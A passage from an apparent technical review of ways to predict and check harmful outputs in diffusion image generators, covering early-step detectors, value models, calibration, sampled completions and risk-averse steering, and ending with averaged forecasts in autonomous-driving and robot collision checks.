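These figures measure how well IGD tells two sources of prompts apart, not how well it predicts harmful images. Its unsafe examples are prompts from I2P, and its safe ones are captions from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Each label depends only on the source, whatever the finished image shows. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* reports that only 32 percent of the images generated from I2P prompts were unsafe, and Han and Lee's detectors flagged 41 percent on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the generator that IGD used. A detector that reproduced IGD's labels perfectly would therefore stop every I2P run, including the majority that produce harmless images.

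Wukong, the detector in the first of those papers, is trained on labels taken from finished images. Its developers used a language model to generate 7,640 prompts and made ten images from each, using different random seeds. A vision-language model, with help from OpenAI's moderation model, labelled every image for seven kinds of harm, and the developers checked about a tenth of the labels by hand. Wukong reads the generator's internal features at step 10 of a run that usually has 50 steps. It reuses the generator's own cross-attention layers, which link words to regions of the picture, to find regions that match words such as "violence" and "sexual". A small trained network turns the result into seven probabilities, one for each kind of harm.

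Wukong was 94.5 percent accurate on its own test prompts, 85.8 percent on I2P, and 92.3 percent on CoPro. The I2P figure is less impressive than it looks, because a detector that always answered "safe" would be right on about 68 percent of those prompts, and more often on the full test, which also included harmless captions. On an A5000 graphics card, stopping at step 10 took about 1.9 seconds, compared with more than 10 seconds for a complete image and a final check.

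### How much of the early signal comes from the prompt

In the first few steps, a generator has little information besides the prompt and random noise. A detector that works well this early may therefore be recognising a dangerous prompt without detecting anything about the particular picture.

IGD's results suggest that this happens. The detector's accuracy on ordinary prompts fell from 91 percent at step 5 to 81 percent at step 15, then rose to 90 percent at step 50, and AUROC followed the same pattern. A detector that depended on how the picture was turning out should have improved as the picture took shape. A likely explanation for the dip is that the predicted noise at step 5 depends strongly on the prompt, and IGD's labels also come from prompts. Irregular training could also produce such a dip.

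The prompt signal reflects more than wording. Yang, Huang and colleagues plotted sexual prompts alongside disguised versions of them. The text embeddings of the two groups were far apart, but the predicted noise overlapped. IGD also reached 90 percent accuracy in a test with toxic prompts from the web forum 4chan that earlier researchers had chosen partly because they resembled MSCOCO captions. It was therefore probably detecting more than the difference in style between I2P prompts and captions.

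Li and colleagues designed their detector to measure how the prompt influences the network at the current noisy state. It compares the network's activations with and without the prompt, both of which classifier-free guidance already computes. The comparison helps catch dangerous requests, but is not enough by itself to predict the final image.

Wukong's data show that the prompt alone is not enough to predict the verdict on an image. Among its own prompts, 90 percent produced at least one unsafe image in ten attempts, but only 54 percent of the images were unsafe. One prompt about fingers tracing bare flesh produced two close-ups of hands, and the labelling model marked one as sexual and the other as safe. Such borderline verdicts also add some noise to the labels.

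At the first step, Wukong's AUROC was already above 0.7 on all three datasets. The prompts alone could explain this, since OpenAI's text moderation reached 0.78 to 0.84 without seeing the images. By step 10, Wukong reached 0.88 to 0.95, which suggests that it had learned something beyond the prompt. But the text filters had not been trained on these image labels. A text classifier trained on them would have been a fairer comparison, because it could have learned how often each kind of prompt leads to harm.

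The ten images per prompt allow a more direct test. One could pair a run that ended safely with one from the same prompt that did not, and count how often the detector scored the unsafe run higher. A detector that used only the prompt would be right half the time. The Wukong paper reports only results pooled across prompts, which don't show how much of the accuracy comes from the individual run rather than the prompt.

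### Learned value models

A closely related tool from work on rewards is the value model, which predicts the finished output's expected reward from a noisy state. Replacing the reward with a harm score turns it into a detector of expected harm. Until recently, building a value model meant either training a small new predictor that used the generator's features but lacked a large reward model's broad knowledge, or extensively retraining an existing reward model to handle noisy inputs.

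*Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) joins the two kinds of network. One of its corresponding authors is Hyungjin Chung, who also led the work on diffusion posterior sampling. The method, StitchVM, has three steps:

1. Keep the first layers of the image generator, which already handle noisy latents, and the later layers of a reward model built for clean images.
2. Find a pair of layers at which a linear map can turn the generator's features into those that the reward model expects. Least squares gives the best map for each pair, so the search is quick.
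3. Add noise to unlabelled images and train the connecting layer and the rest of the reward model to match the original reward model's output on the clean image.

For CLIP and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, this took about 10 GPU-hours at 512×512 pixels and about 25 at 1024×1024. The paper uses the same argument as above to prove that minimizing squared error on the final scores gives $E[r(X) \mid x_t]$.

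The most direct comparison with the clean-estimate approximation uses diffusion posterior sampling, steered by HPSv2, a model of human preferences. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, replacing the gradient of the clean estimate's score with StitchVM's gradient raised the HPSv2 score from 0.335 to 0.348. The score from ImageReward, a preference model not used for steering, rose from 0.96 to 1.22. Unguided images scored 0.95 on ImageReward, so steering with the clean estimate had barely improved that score. Time per image fell from 52.8 seconds to 16.5, and peak memory from 56 gigabytes to 26, because the gradient no longer had to pass through the whole denoiser and decoder.

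These gains may not come entirely from removing the Jensen gap. The shorter gradient path could also make steering more stable, and the researchers tuned the guidance strength separately for each method. They also did not test a harm score. A developer could stitch CLIP and compare pictures with words such as "nudity", as the SFW sampler does, but a moderation service whose layers are not available would need a different method.

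Predictions also became less accurate as the noise increased. On clean images, HPSv3, a larger preference model, picked the image that people preferred 85 percent of the time. The stitched version did so 84 percent of the time at a noise level of 0.5, 81 percent at 0.75 and 76 percent at 0.9. Noise reduced accuracy much more when the task was to match an image to its exact caption. The original CLIP ranked the right caption first 58 percent of the time on clean images, while stitched CLIP did so 53 percent of the time at 0.5, 33 percent at 0.75 and 4 percent at 0.9. A noise level of 0.75 has the same signal-to-noise ratio as $\alpha^2 = 0.1$ in the pixel table. Some of the decline in accuracy is unavoidable, because a very noisy latent could still become many different pictures.

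In practice, StitchVM also departs from the loss in the proof. For CLIP, it matches the embedding of the clean image instead of the score. Similarity is linear in the embedding, so this should come close to expected similarity, except that the model rescales its predicted embedding to length 1, which exaggerates similarity when the completions disagree. For reward models that contain a language model, StitchVM matches the visual features that the language model receives. Squared error favours the average of those features, and the language model then scores that average. Because the language model is highly nonlinear, this can reintroduce the Jensen gap. It would be safer to train a harm detector on the final verdict itself.

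### Rare harms and calibration

A detector is calibrated if, among the states to which it gives a score of 0.05, about 5 percent end in harm. The losses above reward calibration, but only for the mix of examples in training. FlowGuard's training used a sampler that balanced safe and unsafe images. If a share $\pi$ of runs is harmful in actual use, and the states within each class otherwise look the same as in training, the correct odds of harm are

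$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{q}{1-q} \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

where $q$ is the output of a detector trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples. If 1 percent of runs are harmful, an output of 0.5 means a risk of 1 percent, and even an output of 0.99 means only 50 percent. FlowGuard normally flags anything above 0.5.

On Stable Diffusion 3, where half of the test images were unsafe, FlowGuard's precision and recall imply that it flagged about 8 percent of the safe ones. If only 1 percent of runs were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, about nine in ten flagged runs would be false alarms.

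The formula can correct such a detector if the operator has a good estimate of $\pi$. Other calibration errors are harder to correct. The model that labelled FlowGuard's training images had instructions to choose "unsafe" if there was any reasonable doubt, so the detector may predict a stricter verdict than a human reviewer would give. A detector can also rank prompts well and still be poorly calibrated. A three-layer version of IGD had a slightly higher AUROC than the standard five-layer version, 0.965 compared with 0.955. But its accuracy was 50 percent, no better than guessing, because the threshold was in the wrong place.

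The training data may contain very few examples of rare harms. If one run in 1,000 produces a certain kind of harm, 5,000 runs contain about five examples. Squared error also barely penalizes a detector for missing small risks, since predicting 0 for a state with a 3 percent risk raises the expected loss by only 0.0009. Cross-entropy penalizes such confident errors more, but it doesn't add examples. A developer can generate more with dangerous prompts, but then has to correct for the higher share of harmful runs, and those examples may not resemble the rare failures on ordinary prompts.

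### When the generator or the guard changes

Expected harm depends on the process that finishes the picture, so changing the generator, the prompts or the strength of guidance can change the correct prediction for the same noisy state. StitchVM, for example, trains with an empty prompt. For a noisy state from the street protest, its training target averages over every image in its training data that fits the state, including images that the protest prompt makes very unlikely.

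A model trained to score one generator's outputs can sometimes be used on another with little harm. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* used a value model built on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to steer the larger version, which shares its latent format, and the results were similar to those from a value model built on the larger version. But FlowGuard's misses on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 show that a new map into a common picture format is not always enough to make a detector work on a different generator.

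A detector trained on unguarded runs predicts how the picture would turn out without further intervention. That is useful for deciding whether to intervene, but the prediction may be wrong after the guard has altered the prompt or pushed the latent into an unusual state. Steering by the detector's gradient makes this worse, because it pushes the latent toward states with a low predicted risk, which may include states where the prediction is wrong. Training on guarded runs as well would help, but the developer would have to repeat it whenever the guard changed.

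### A correct risk of 5 percent

Suppose a perfectly calibrated detector assigns a 5 percent risk to each of 100 noisy states. About five of the runs will end in harm. If fresh noise in the remaining steps decides which five, no detector can pick them out yet. If the sampler adds no noise, the state already determines the outcome, but predicting it may take as much computation as finishing the picture.

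A threshold of 0.5 lets all 100 runs continue. An operator who considers one harmful picture as bad as losing 20 harmless ones should stop any run with a risk above 1 in 21, or 4.8 percent. That operator would stop all 100 runs and lose about 95 harmless pictures. This calculation would not work with a plug-in score, because the score is not a probability. Even the correct probability does not show which five runs are harmful, so an operator who wants to keep the other 95 has to let the runs continue and check again later.

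## Judging sampled completions and the finished output

A check can also measure expected harm directly. It finishes the picture several times from the same noisy state, scores each result and averages the scores. With $K$ completions $X^{(1)}, \dots, X^{(K)}$, this Monte Carlo estimate is

$$\hat{H} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} h\big(X^{(k)}\big)$$

The classifier scores only complete pictures, so there is no Jensen gap and the estimate is right on average for any $K$. Scoring does not need a gradient, so an outside moderation service would work as well as a local network, but the number of completions needed is a difficulty.

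### How many completions a check needs

Suppose all $K$ completions turn out harmless. The highest probability of harm that would still produce this result 5 percent of the time solves $(1-p)^K = 0.05$, which gives

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/K}$$

or about $3/K$ when $K$ is large. After eight clean completions the bound is 31 percent. In other words, eight harmless pictures in a row do not rule out, at 95 percent confidence, that nearly a third of the completions are harmful. Bringing the bound down to 1 percent takes about 300.

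The table also shows the compute for a check at step 15 of 50, where each rollout takes 35 more steps. The table's other addition is the chance that the batch contains no harmful picture when the true risk is 3 percent, as in the street protest.

| Completions, all harmless | 95 percent bound on the risk | Chance of missing a 3 percent risk | Compute, in complete images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 78% | 5.6 |
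| 20 | 14% | 54% | 14 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5% | 70 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 0.01% | 209 |

Tail risk needs still more, because the worst 5 percent of 20 completions is a single picture.

Small batches are much better at catching common harm than rare harm. If half the completions are harmful, a batch of eight will include at least one harmful picture 99.6 percent of the time. A plug-in score can miss even a state in which every completion is harmful, so eight rollouts would be a real improvement for an operator who only wants to stop the worst runs. The methods below try to make better use of each completion or reduce the compute each one takes. Most of their developers wanted to raise a reward rather than estimate a risk, and none of the experiments described here used a harm score.

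### Gaussian completions and weighted particles

The approach that takes the least compute is to sample completions from an assumed distribution. Loss-guided diffusion, which Jiaming Song and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a Gaussian centred on the posterior mean, with a variance that the user picks by hand. Potaptchik, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) write in *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* that this method refines the single-point approximation in diffusion posterior sampling but is still biased and often fails when the completions form several modes.

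In the black-or-white pixel example, when both values are equally likely and both harmful, the plug-in score is 0 but the true risk is 1. A Gaussian with the right mean and variance puts 62 percent of its samples beyond the check's threshold of 0.5, so sampling from it recovers most of the risk but not all. If only the middle is harmful, the Gaussian gives an estimated risk of 38 percent when the true risk is zero. For pictures, adding independent noise to a blurred average also produces a grainy blur, which was probably not in the classifier's training data.

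Particle methods use real runs. Wu, Trippe and Naesseth (2023), in *Practical and Asymptotically Exact Conditional Sampling in Diffusion Models*, introduced the Twisted Diffusion Sampler, which advances a set of runs, called particles, in parallel. After each step it gives every particle a weight, then resamples, so that promising particles get copied and unpromising ones disappear. In the notation used for rewards above, the weight is

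$$w = \frac{p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)}{m(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)} \cdot \frac{\exp\big(\lambda\, r(\hat{x}_0(x_{t-1}))\big)}{\exp\big(\lambda\, r(\hat{x}_0(x_t))\big)}$$

where $p$ is the model's own step and $m$ is a step steered by the reward gradient. The clean estimate $\hat{x}_0$ appears in both parts of the second fraction, so the sampler relies on plug-in scores throughout. Yet it is exact in the limit of infinitely many particles. Each plug-in score enters once in a numerator and once, a step later, in a denominator, so over a whole run they cancel. Only the last one survives, and by then the clean estimate is the finished picture.

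With few particles the cancellation doesn't help much, because a run eliminated by a bad early score does not come back. Even so, Wu and colleagues report gains over cruder heuristics with as few as two particles. Oh, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment*, are more pessimistic about rare targets. The number of particles needed can grow exponentially with the divergence between the starting distribution and the desired one. They prove that if a share $\varepsilon$ of starting points leads to high reward, and the reward gap is large, this divergence is at least of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Exponentiating gives something like $1/\varepsilon$ particles, roughly the number needed to generate pictures at random and keep the good ones.

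### Diffusion Tree Sampling

Jain and colleagues drop the clean estimate and score only finished outputs, but they keep every score and reuse it. Their method, Diffusion Tree Sampling, stores the noisy states it has visited as a tree, with pure noise near the root and finished outputs at the leaves. It repeats four phases:

1. Selection: walk down from the root, choosing among the stored states with probabilities that favour high estimated value.
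2. Expansion: at a state that has room for another branch, take one fresh denoising step and add the result to the tree.
3. Rollout: run the sampler from there to a finished output, storing the states along the way.
4. Backup: score the output and update the value of every state on the path, using the soft value formula to combine the values of its branches.

A noisy state's value comes from the actual scores of the finished images generated from it. The samples converge to the desired distribution as the number of rollouts goes to infinity. A search version always follows the highest-valued branch to look for a single good output.

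To test the values themselves, Jain and colleagues ran 1,000 rollouts from each of a set of noisy states in a two-dimensional problem and treated the result as the truth. The score of the clean estimate and the score of one complete deterministic rollout both had high bias and high variance, which generally got worse with more noise. Even a realistic completion is therefore a poor guide to the distribution of possible completions when used alone. The tree reduced both bias and variance.

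On handwritten digits and small photographs, the method matched the best alternative's image quality with up to ten times less compute. In text-to-image generation and text completion, the search version matched best-of-N (generating N outputs and keeping the highest-scoring one) with up to five times less compute. These savings are relative to very large amounts of compute. Some published comparisons used 100,000 generator calls per prompt, enough for 2,000 ordinary 50-step images. The tree's benefit also depends on reuse, and a service that receives a prompt once and returns one picture has little to reuse.

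### One-step completions

A more direct solution is to train a network to produce a random completion in one call. Two groups published this approach at almost the same time. Potaptchik and colleagues call their model a Meta Flow Map. Holderrieth, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diamond Maps*, call the equivalent model a Posterior Diamond Map.

Both build on flow maps, networks that compress the many steps of a deterministic sampler into one jump from a noisy state to the output. An ordinary flow map always returns the same picture for the same state. The new models take a second input, a fresh draw of noise $\varepsilon$, and return

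$$X = \Phi(\varepsilon;\, t, x_t)$$

so that different draws give different completions of the same $x_t$.

Training adds independent noise to a clean image twice, producing two noisy copies. The network receives one copy as the fixed state $x_t$ and learns to denoise the other. Given the first copy, the original image is a random draw from the possible completions, so the network learns to generate from that distribution. A further loss teaches it to complete the whole denoising path in one step.

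A developer who already has a diffusion model can sample completions without retraining it, though slowly. GLASS Flows, a 2025 method, does this by merging the two noisy copies into a single, cleaner one that an ordinary denoiser can handle. The same merging gives an exact answer when a measurement covers the whole image with equal noise. Both groups use this slow sampler as the teacher for their fast samplers.

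With one call per completion, 299 completions take about as much generator time as six complete images, instead of 209. The check still has to decode and classify 299 pictures, which may now take longer than the generator calls.

These estimates are exact only with perfect training and unlimited samples. Holderrieth and colleagues note that a flow map's error grows with the number of steps it compresses. On ImageNet, the Meta Flow Map scored an FID of 3.72 in one step and 1.97 in four, modestly worse than the 2.16 and 1.51 of the deterministic flow map it started from. But FID would barely change if the sampler never produced a completion that should appear 1 percent of the time. This defect would be especially serious for a safety check because drawing more samples would not reveal it.

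Potaptchik and colleagues also compared value estimates from 200 one-step completions with estimates from 200 slow rollouts. The one-step estimates correlated with the slow ones better than those from GLASS Flows did at every noise level and compute budget tested. But a constant bias would not lower the correlation, and the test covered only pictures of tabby cats. In their theorem on steering, the error falls as the numbers of steps and samples grow, but the theorem's constant increases exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the theorem doesn't establish how many samples an image needs.

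Guiding pictures of tabby cats with one completion per step gave higher rewards than the best of 1,000 unguided pictures on three reward models, and used less than a hundredth of the generator calls. With a single sample, the logarithm and exponential in the soft value cancel, leaving the gradient of one picture's reward. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from scoring a realistic picture instead of a blur, rather than from an accurate estimate over many possible endings.

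Holderrieth and colleagues offer another version, Weighted Diamond Maps, that needs only an ordinary flow map. It adds some noise back to $x_t$, jumps to a finished picture, and repeats with different noise. The pictures do not follow the right distribution, so the theory corrects for this with weights. In the large text-to-image experiments, the full weights were numerically unmanageable, so the researchers kept only the part that depends on the reward. The theorem no longer covers that version, but it raised a distilled FLUX model's score from 0.57 to 0.79 on GenEval, a test of whether pictures contain what the prompt asked for. Best-of-N scored 0.75. Time per image rose from 11 seconds to 483.

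The one-step models don't directly help if the generator adds no noise while sampling, because they sample from all outputs consistent with the noisy state, including ones that a deterministic run can no longer reach. An ordinary flow map works better here because it predicts, in one call, where this particular run will end.

### Approximate scores with an exact target

Jeon and Tao (2026), in *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets*, accept that scores of unfinished states will be wrong and design the sampler so that the errors don't affect where it ends up. Their method, CS-VGB, uses approximate scores, which may be plug-in scores, to choose whether to denoise a state further or add noise and try again.

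The design resembles a random walk on a network of weighted links, which in the long run visits each place in proportion to the total weight of its links. A link between two noisy states $x$ and $y$ has a weight equal to the model's probability of making that move times $\sqrt{\hat{V}(x)\hat{V}(y)}$, where $\hat{V}$ is the approximate score. For a link to a finished picture $y$, the true reward $r(y)$ replaces the square root. Finished pictures have no other links, so the walk visits each one in proportion to its reward times its probability under the original model, whatever $\hat{V}$ is.

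Bad scores still make sampling take longer to approach the correct distribution. In a two-dimensional test with heavily distorted scores, the distance from that distribution was 2.78 after each chain had returned 512 finished samples. It fell to 1.07 after 32,768 samples, close to the 1.00 that exact scores gave. Under the same distortion, particle methods and noisy guidance kept the wrong proportions between modes.

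The guarantee holds only if the denoising and noising moves match, because a mismatch biases the result and more updates cannot remove the bias. The theorem on speed also requires every output to have a reward above some positive minimum, so it doesn't cover a strict veto that gives harmful pictures a reward of zero. The versions used for image generation and robot planning take shortcuts, so the guarantee no longer applies to them. They still did well at large budgets. The gradient-guided version used 5.8 times fewer calls than a guided Meta Flow Map and reached a slightly higher preference score.

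The methods differ in where they still depend on an average:

| Method | Source of completions | Clean estimate inside? | Exact only with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-guided diffusion | Gaussian samples | Yes, as the centre | Completions that really follow the chosen Gaussian |
| Twisted Diffusion Sampler | Parallel runs | Yes, in weights and steering | Unlimited particles |
| Diffusion Tree Sampling | Full rollouts | No | Unlimited rollouts |
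| Meta Flow Maps, Posterior Diamond Maps | One-step learned sampler | No | Perfect training, unlimited samples |
| CS-VGB | Repeated denoising and noising | Allowed, to guide exploration | True final reward, matched moves, unlimited updates |

### An exact average is still an average

Even a perfect calculation of expected harm would not separate a rare, severe outcome from a mild, certain one, as tail risk does.

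The soft value, which most of these methods estimate, is even less suited to raising an alarm. In the earlier example, where 3 percent of completions had a reward of −10, the exact soft value was −0.03, and it would still be −0.03 if their reward were −1,000. This is because the soft value describes what a perfectly steered sampler could achieve from this state, and such a sampler would avoid those completions. That makes it the right quantity for steering, but an operator who used it to decide whether an unsteered run may continue would treat a minor problem and a catastrophe the same way.

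Liang and Yu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees*, steer by tail risk instead. For a cost $c(X)$, which could be a harm score, their sampler minimizes

$$(1 - w)\,E[c(X)] + w\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta[c(X)] + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}$$

Here $\beta$ is the worst share of outputs, $w$ sets how much the tail counts, and the last term penalizes departures from the original model, with strength $\tau$. The tail term has a convenient form:

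$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta[c(X)] = \min_\eta \Big\{ \eta + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\, E\big[(c(X) - \eta)^+\big] \Big\}$$

where $(\cdot)^+$ replaces negative values with zero. For the protest picture, with a 3 percent risk and a worst share of 5 percent, the best threshold is $\eta = 0$ and the formula gives $0.03/0.05 = 0.6$, as before.

Once $\eta$ is fixed, this is an ordinary steering problem with a modified cost. With $w = 1$, only the excess above the threshold counts. The algorithm first generates a batch of unsteered outputs and finds $\eta$ by ternary search, which repeatedly compares two points inside an interval and discards a third of it. It then steers with an existing method, SVDD. At each denoising step, SVDD draws several candidates for the next state and picks one at random, favouring those with a low estimated future cost.

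Like the learned value models and detectors that use final verdicts, the networks that produce these estimates in the experiments are trained on finished rollouts of the unsteered model. One network predicts the average cost, $E[c(X) \mid x_t]$, and another predicts the average excess, $E[(c(X) - \eta)^+ \mid x_t]$; neither uses a clean estimate. Liang and Yu acknowledge that the combination of these estimates is a practical surrogate, which would differ from the exact soft value even if the networks were perfect.

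On a heavy-tailed synthetic problem with a worst share of 20 percent, ordinary SVDD cut the tail risk from 8.38 to 1.34, and the CVaR version cut it to 1.02. The average cost also fell, from 0.71 to 0.59, although the method doesn't guarantee this. About 2 percent of ordinary SVDD's samples exceeded the unsteered model's 80th percentile of cost, while none of the CVaR version's 10,000 samples did. Liang and Yu rightly warn that this doesn't prove the probability is zero. In a separate test of 50,000 samples with the same risk settings, the rate was 0.004 percent, or about two samples.

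Their image experiments include a comparison with a "plug-in" version that saves compute by skipping the second network. It uses $(E[c(X) \mid x_t] - \eta)^+$, the excess of the average cost, in place of the average excess. By Jensen's inequality, this can understate the average excess but never overstate it. If 3 percent of completions cost 1, the rest cost 0 and $\eta = 0.5$, the plug-in excess is 0 and the true one is 0.015. This is the same mistake as scoring an averaged picture, except that it averages costs.

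The table shows the average among the worst 20 percent for Stable Diffusion 1.5, with the picture's JPEG file size as the cost.

| Steering | Cat | Dog | Rabbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 123.4 | 132.3 | 144.2 |
| SVDD, expected cost | 89.7 | 90.6 | 102.6 |
| SVDD, plug-in CVaR | 83.4 | 73.9 | 84.0 |
| SVDD, learned CVaR | 78.4 | 71.2 | 82.9 |

The learned version was better for all three prompts, but the plug-in version achieved most of the improvement. The two were about equal when the cost was a low aesthetic score or when a particle method replaced SVDD. So this Jensen gap was fairly small. File size is also an easy test because it varies gradually and depends on the whole picture. The plug-in version should do much worse on a rare, severe harm, because such a harm would leave the average cost well below the threshold.

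The finite-sample guarantees are of little use at these settings because the bound multiplies errors in the value estimates by a factor that grows exponentially with the range of costs divided by $\beta\tau$. In the synthetic problem, costs run from 0 to 50, $\beta$ is 0.2 and $\tau$ is 1, so the factor includes $e^{250}$.

### Scoring the finished output

A check on the finished picture scores the picture itself rather than a prediction of it, so it avoids averaging, denoiser error and sampling error. It takes one classifier call. If a picture fails, the system can generate another.

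This simple loop samples exactly from the model's own distribution restricted to the pictures that the classifier accepts. The elaborate methods above approach the same distribution in the limit if the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. The loop takes little extra compute when most pictures pass. Best-of-N, which also scores only finished outputs, becomes wasteful when good outputs are rare. Tree search and one-step completions save compute in that case.

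The classifier still makes errors, and retrying can make their effect worse. Suppose it misses 10 percent of harmful pictures and passes every harmless one. On a prompt with a 3 percent risk, 0.3 percent of the released pictures are harmful. On an attack prompt where 99 percent of pictures are harmful, the loop releases a picture after about nine attempts on average, and 91 percent of released pictures are harmful because the classifier's misses far outnumber the safe pictures. An operator should therefore refuse a prompt after a few failures. Exact steering would converge to the same 91 percent, because it is exact only with respect to the classifier.

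The other drawbacks of waiting depend on the product. A user whose picture fails the check has to wait for the whole run, and for another one if the system retries. That delay matters for a generator that takes a minute but hardly at all for a fast one. Holderrieth and colleagues list 23 seconds per image for FLUX.1-dev and 0.2 seconds for SANA-Sprint, a distilled model, so an early check would save almost no time on SANA-Sprint.

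If a service streams video or text as it is generated, the user has already seen any harmful part by the time a final check runs. The service can hold back the whole output until it has been checked, which gives up the benefit of streaming, or it can check and release short segments one at a time. Checking segments gives an exact score for each one, but it can miss harm that depends on several segments together unless the classifier is also given the earlier ones. Even then, the user may already have seen the first half of a set of dangerous instructions before the classifier detects the harm.

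A safety check on a physical or otherwise irreversible action has to judge the consequences before they happen. A robot can score its complete plan before it moves, so it doesn't need to predict the plan itself. But whether the plan ends in a collision also depends on what the people and vehicles around it do next, which the robot does have to predict.

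## Averaged forecasts in driving and robot planning

A traffic forecast that averages several possible movements of a pedestrian or driver causes the same error as an averaged picture. In the traffic case, the geometry is simple enough to calculate the error by hand.

### A pedestrian who steps left or right

Suppose a pedestrian ahead of a car will step 2 m to the left or 2 m to the right, with equal chance. A collision means the car passes within 1.5 m of the pedestrian. The average of the two future positions is midway between them, where the pedestrian will not be.

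A car that passes 2 m to the right of the middle is 2 m from the pedestrian's average position, so a check against the average allows it, even though it hits the pedestrian half the time. The same check flags a car that drives straight through the middle, although that car stays 2 m from the pedestrian in both outcomes. The Jensen gap is 0.5 for the first path and −1 for the second.

| Car's distance from the middle | Check against the average | True risk of collision |
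|---|---|---|
| Under 0.5 m | Flags | 0% |
| 0.5 to 1.5 m | Flags | 50% |
| 1.5 to 3.5 m | Passes | 50% |
| Over 3.5 m | Passes | 0% |

The error gets worse when a planner uses the check to choose a path. If the car's preferred route runs through the middle, the smallest change that satisfies the check is a 1.5 m swerve. That swerve takes the car from a path with no risk to one with a 50 percent risk.

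Reporting the spread of the forecast doesn't solve the problem if the forecast is still a single Gaussian. A Gaussian with the correct mean and variance gives a 55 percent risk for the path through the middle and a 36 percent risk for the path 2 m to the right, so the planner would still prefer the path to the right, which is the dangerous one.

### Keeping the modes apart

A forecaster trained with squared error learns the average position for the same reason that a denoiser learns the posterior mean. Christopher Bishop addressed this in 1994 with mixture density networks. One of his examples was a robot arm with two joints, which can often reach the same point with its elbow up or down. Averaging the two sets of joint angles puts the hand somewhere else. Bishop's networks instead output a mixture of Gaussians,

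$$p(x) = \sum_k \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_k, \sigma_k^2)$$

where $\pi_k$ is the probability of mode $k$. Training maximizes the probability that the mixture gives to the observed outcome. For the pedestrian, this favours one narrow Gaussian on each side over a wide one in the middle.

Modern traffic forecasters also assign each training example to one mode. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Under Safety-Critical Scenarios*, describe a model based on the Motion Transformer (MTR), a leading forecaster. MTR starts from 64 typical endpoints. For each training example, the loss trains only the trajectory assigned to the endpoint closest to where the vehicle ended up. A second loss trains the probabilities of the modes. An example of a pedestrian stepping left therefore doesn't pull the trajectory for stepping right toward the middle. Averaging can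 still happen within a mode. If some cars pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right before ending at the same place, both paths train the same trajectory.

Separate modes also help only if one of them is close to what happens. Wang and colleagues argue that public driving datasets leave out dangerous situations, so forecasters trained on them predict overly friendly driving. The best of MTR's six forecasts was off by an average of 0.52 m in ordinary traffic and 1.94 m in simulated near-crashes, even after retraining on such cases. The miss rate rose from 12 to 36 percent. Taking the best of six forecasts also ignores their probabilities, which a collision check may need.

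### A risk limit for every mode

Given separate modes, a planner can require a low risk of collision in each of them. Nair, Govindarajan and colleagues (2021) do this in *Stochastic MPC with Multi-modal Predictions for Traffic Intersections*. Their planner uses a chance constraint, which caps the probability of a collision at $\varepsilon$, here 5 percent. If the cap holds in every mode, it also holds for the whole forecast:

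$$P(\text{collision}) = \sum_j p_j\, P(\text{collision} \mid \text{mode } j) \le \varepsilon \sum_j p_j = \varepsilon$$

The reverse isn't true, because a plan that is certain to cause a collision in a mode with a 4 percent probability satisfies an overall cap of 5 percent but fails the cap for that mode. The cap for each mode is therefore stricter, and it doesn't depend on accurate mode probabilities from the forecaster. In the pedestrian example, it rejects the path 2 m to the right and accepts the path through the middle.

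The guarantee covers only the modes that the planner keeps. Nair and colleagues' forecaster uses 16 typical trajectories, and the planner keeps the three most likely and rescales their probabilities. If the discarded modes have a combined probability of 4 percent, the real cap on risk could be as high as 8.8 percent instead of 5 percent. The cap also applies separately to each of the plan's ten time steps, so the theory alone allows a total risk of up to 50 percent over two seconds. The real risk should usually be much lower, because the car keeps replanning and a near miss tends to affect several steps at once.

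There may be no single sequence of steering and braking commands that is safe in every mode, so Nair and colleagues let the planned commands depend on how the other car moves. In three simulated intersection scenarios, this planner always found a solution, while two versions limited to a fixed sequence found one as little as 78 percent of the time and braked when they found none. Nair and colleagues don't report collision rates or test a planner that uses an average forecast, so the experiment doesn't show how many collisions were prevented by using separate modes.

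### When one safe mode is enough

The rule for combining the modes matters as much as the forecasts. In *A Multimodal Stochastic Planning Approach for Navigation and Multi-Robot Coordination* (Gonzales, Oh and Moore, 2025), each robot shares several candidate plans with its teammates. When a robot tests a new path, it estimates the probability of a collision with each of a teammate's plans, and it rejects the path only if the risk is too high for all of them. A path that is certain to hit a teammate under one plan can therefore pass if another of the teammate's plans avoids the collision.

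In the pedestrian example, this rule would accept every path, because no single path collides with the pedestrian on both the left and the right, so each path is safe in at least one mode. It would even accept paths between 0.5 and 1.5 m from the middle, which a check against the average correctly flags.

The rule makes more sense for cooperating robots because the modes are options the team can choose between. After each planning round, a central program tries every combination of the robots' current plans and picks the best-scoring one without collisions. A robot whose first plan would cause a crash can use its second. If every combination has collisions, the program picks the one with the fewest violations, so even this step doesn't guarantee that the robots avoid each other.

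In a test with one real model car and two virtual ones, giving each robot two candidate plans instead of one raised the number of collision-free trials from 1 of 10 to 8 of 10. But a planner can't rely on a pedestrian to choose whichever side suits the car. For people and vehicles outside the planner's control, a safety check should count a dangerous mode even if another mode is safe.

### Plans that branch

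Avoiding every possible behaviour of another driver for the whole length of a plan can make a car so cautious that it never merges or crosses. A scenario tree reduces this problem by giving each behaviour its own branch. All branches share the same commands until a branching time, when the car is expected to be able to identify the other driver's behaviour. After that, each branch only has to avoid its own behaviour. The plan is safe if the other driver follows one of the branches and the car can identify which one by the branching time.

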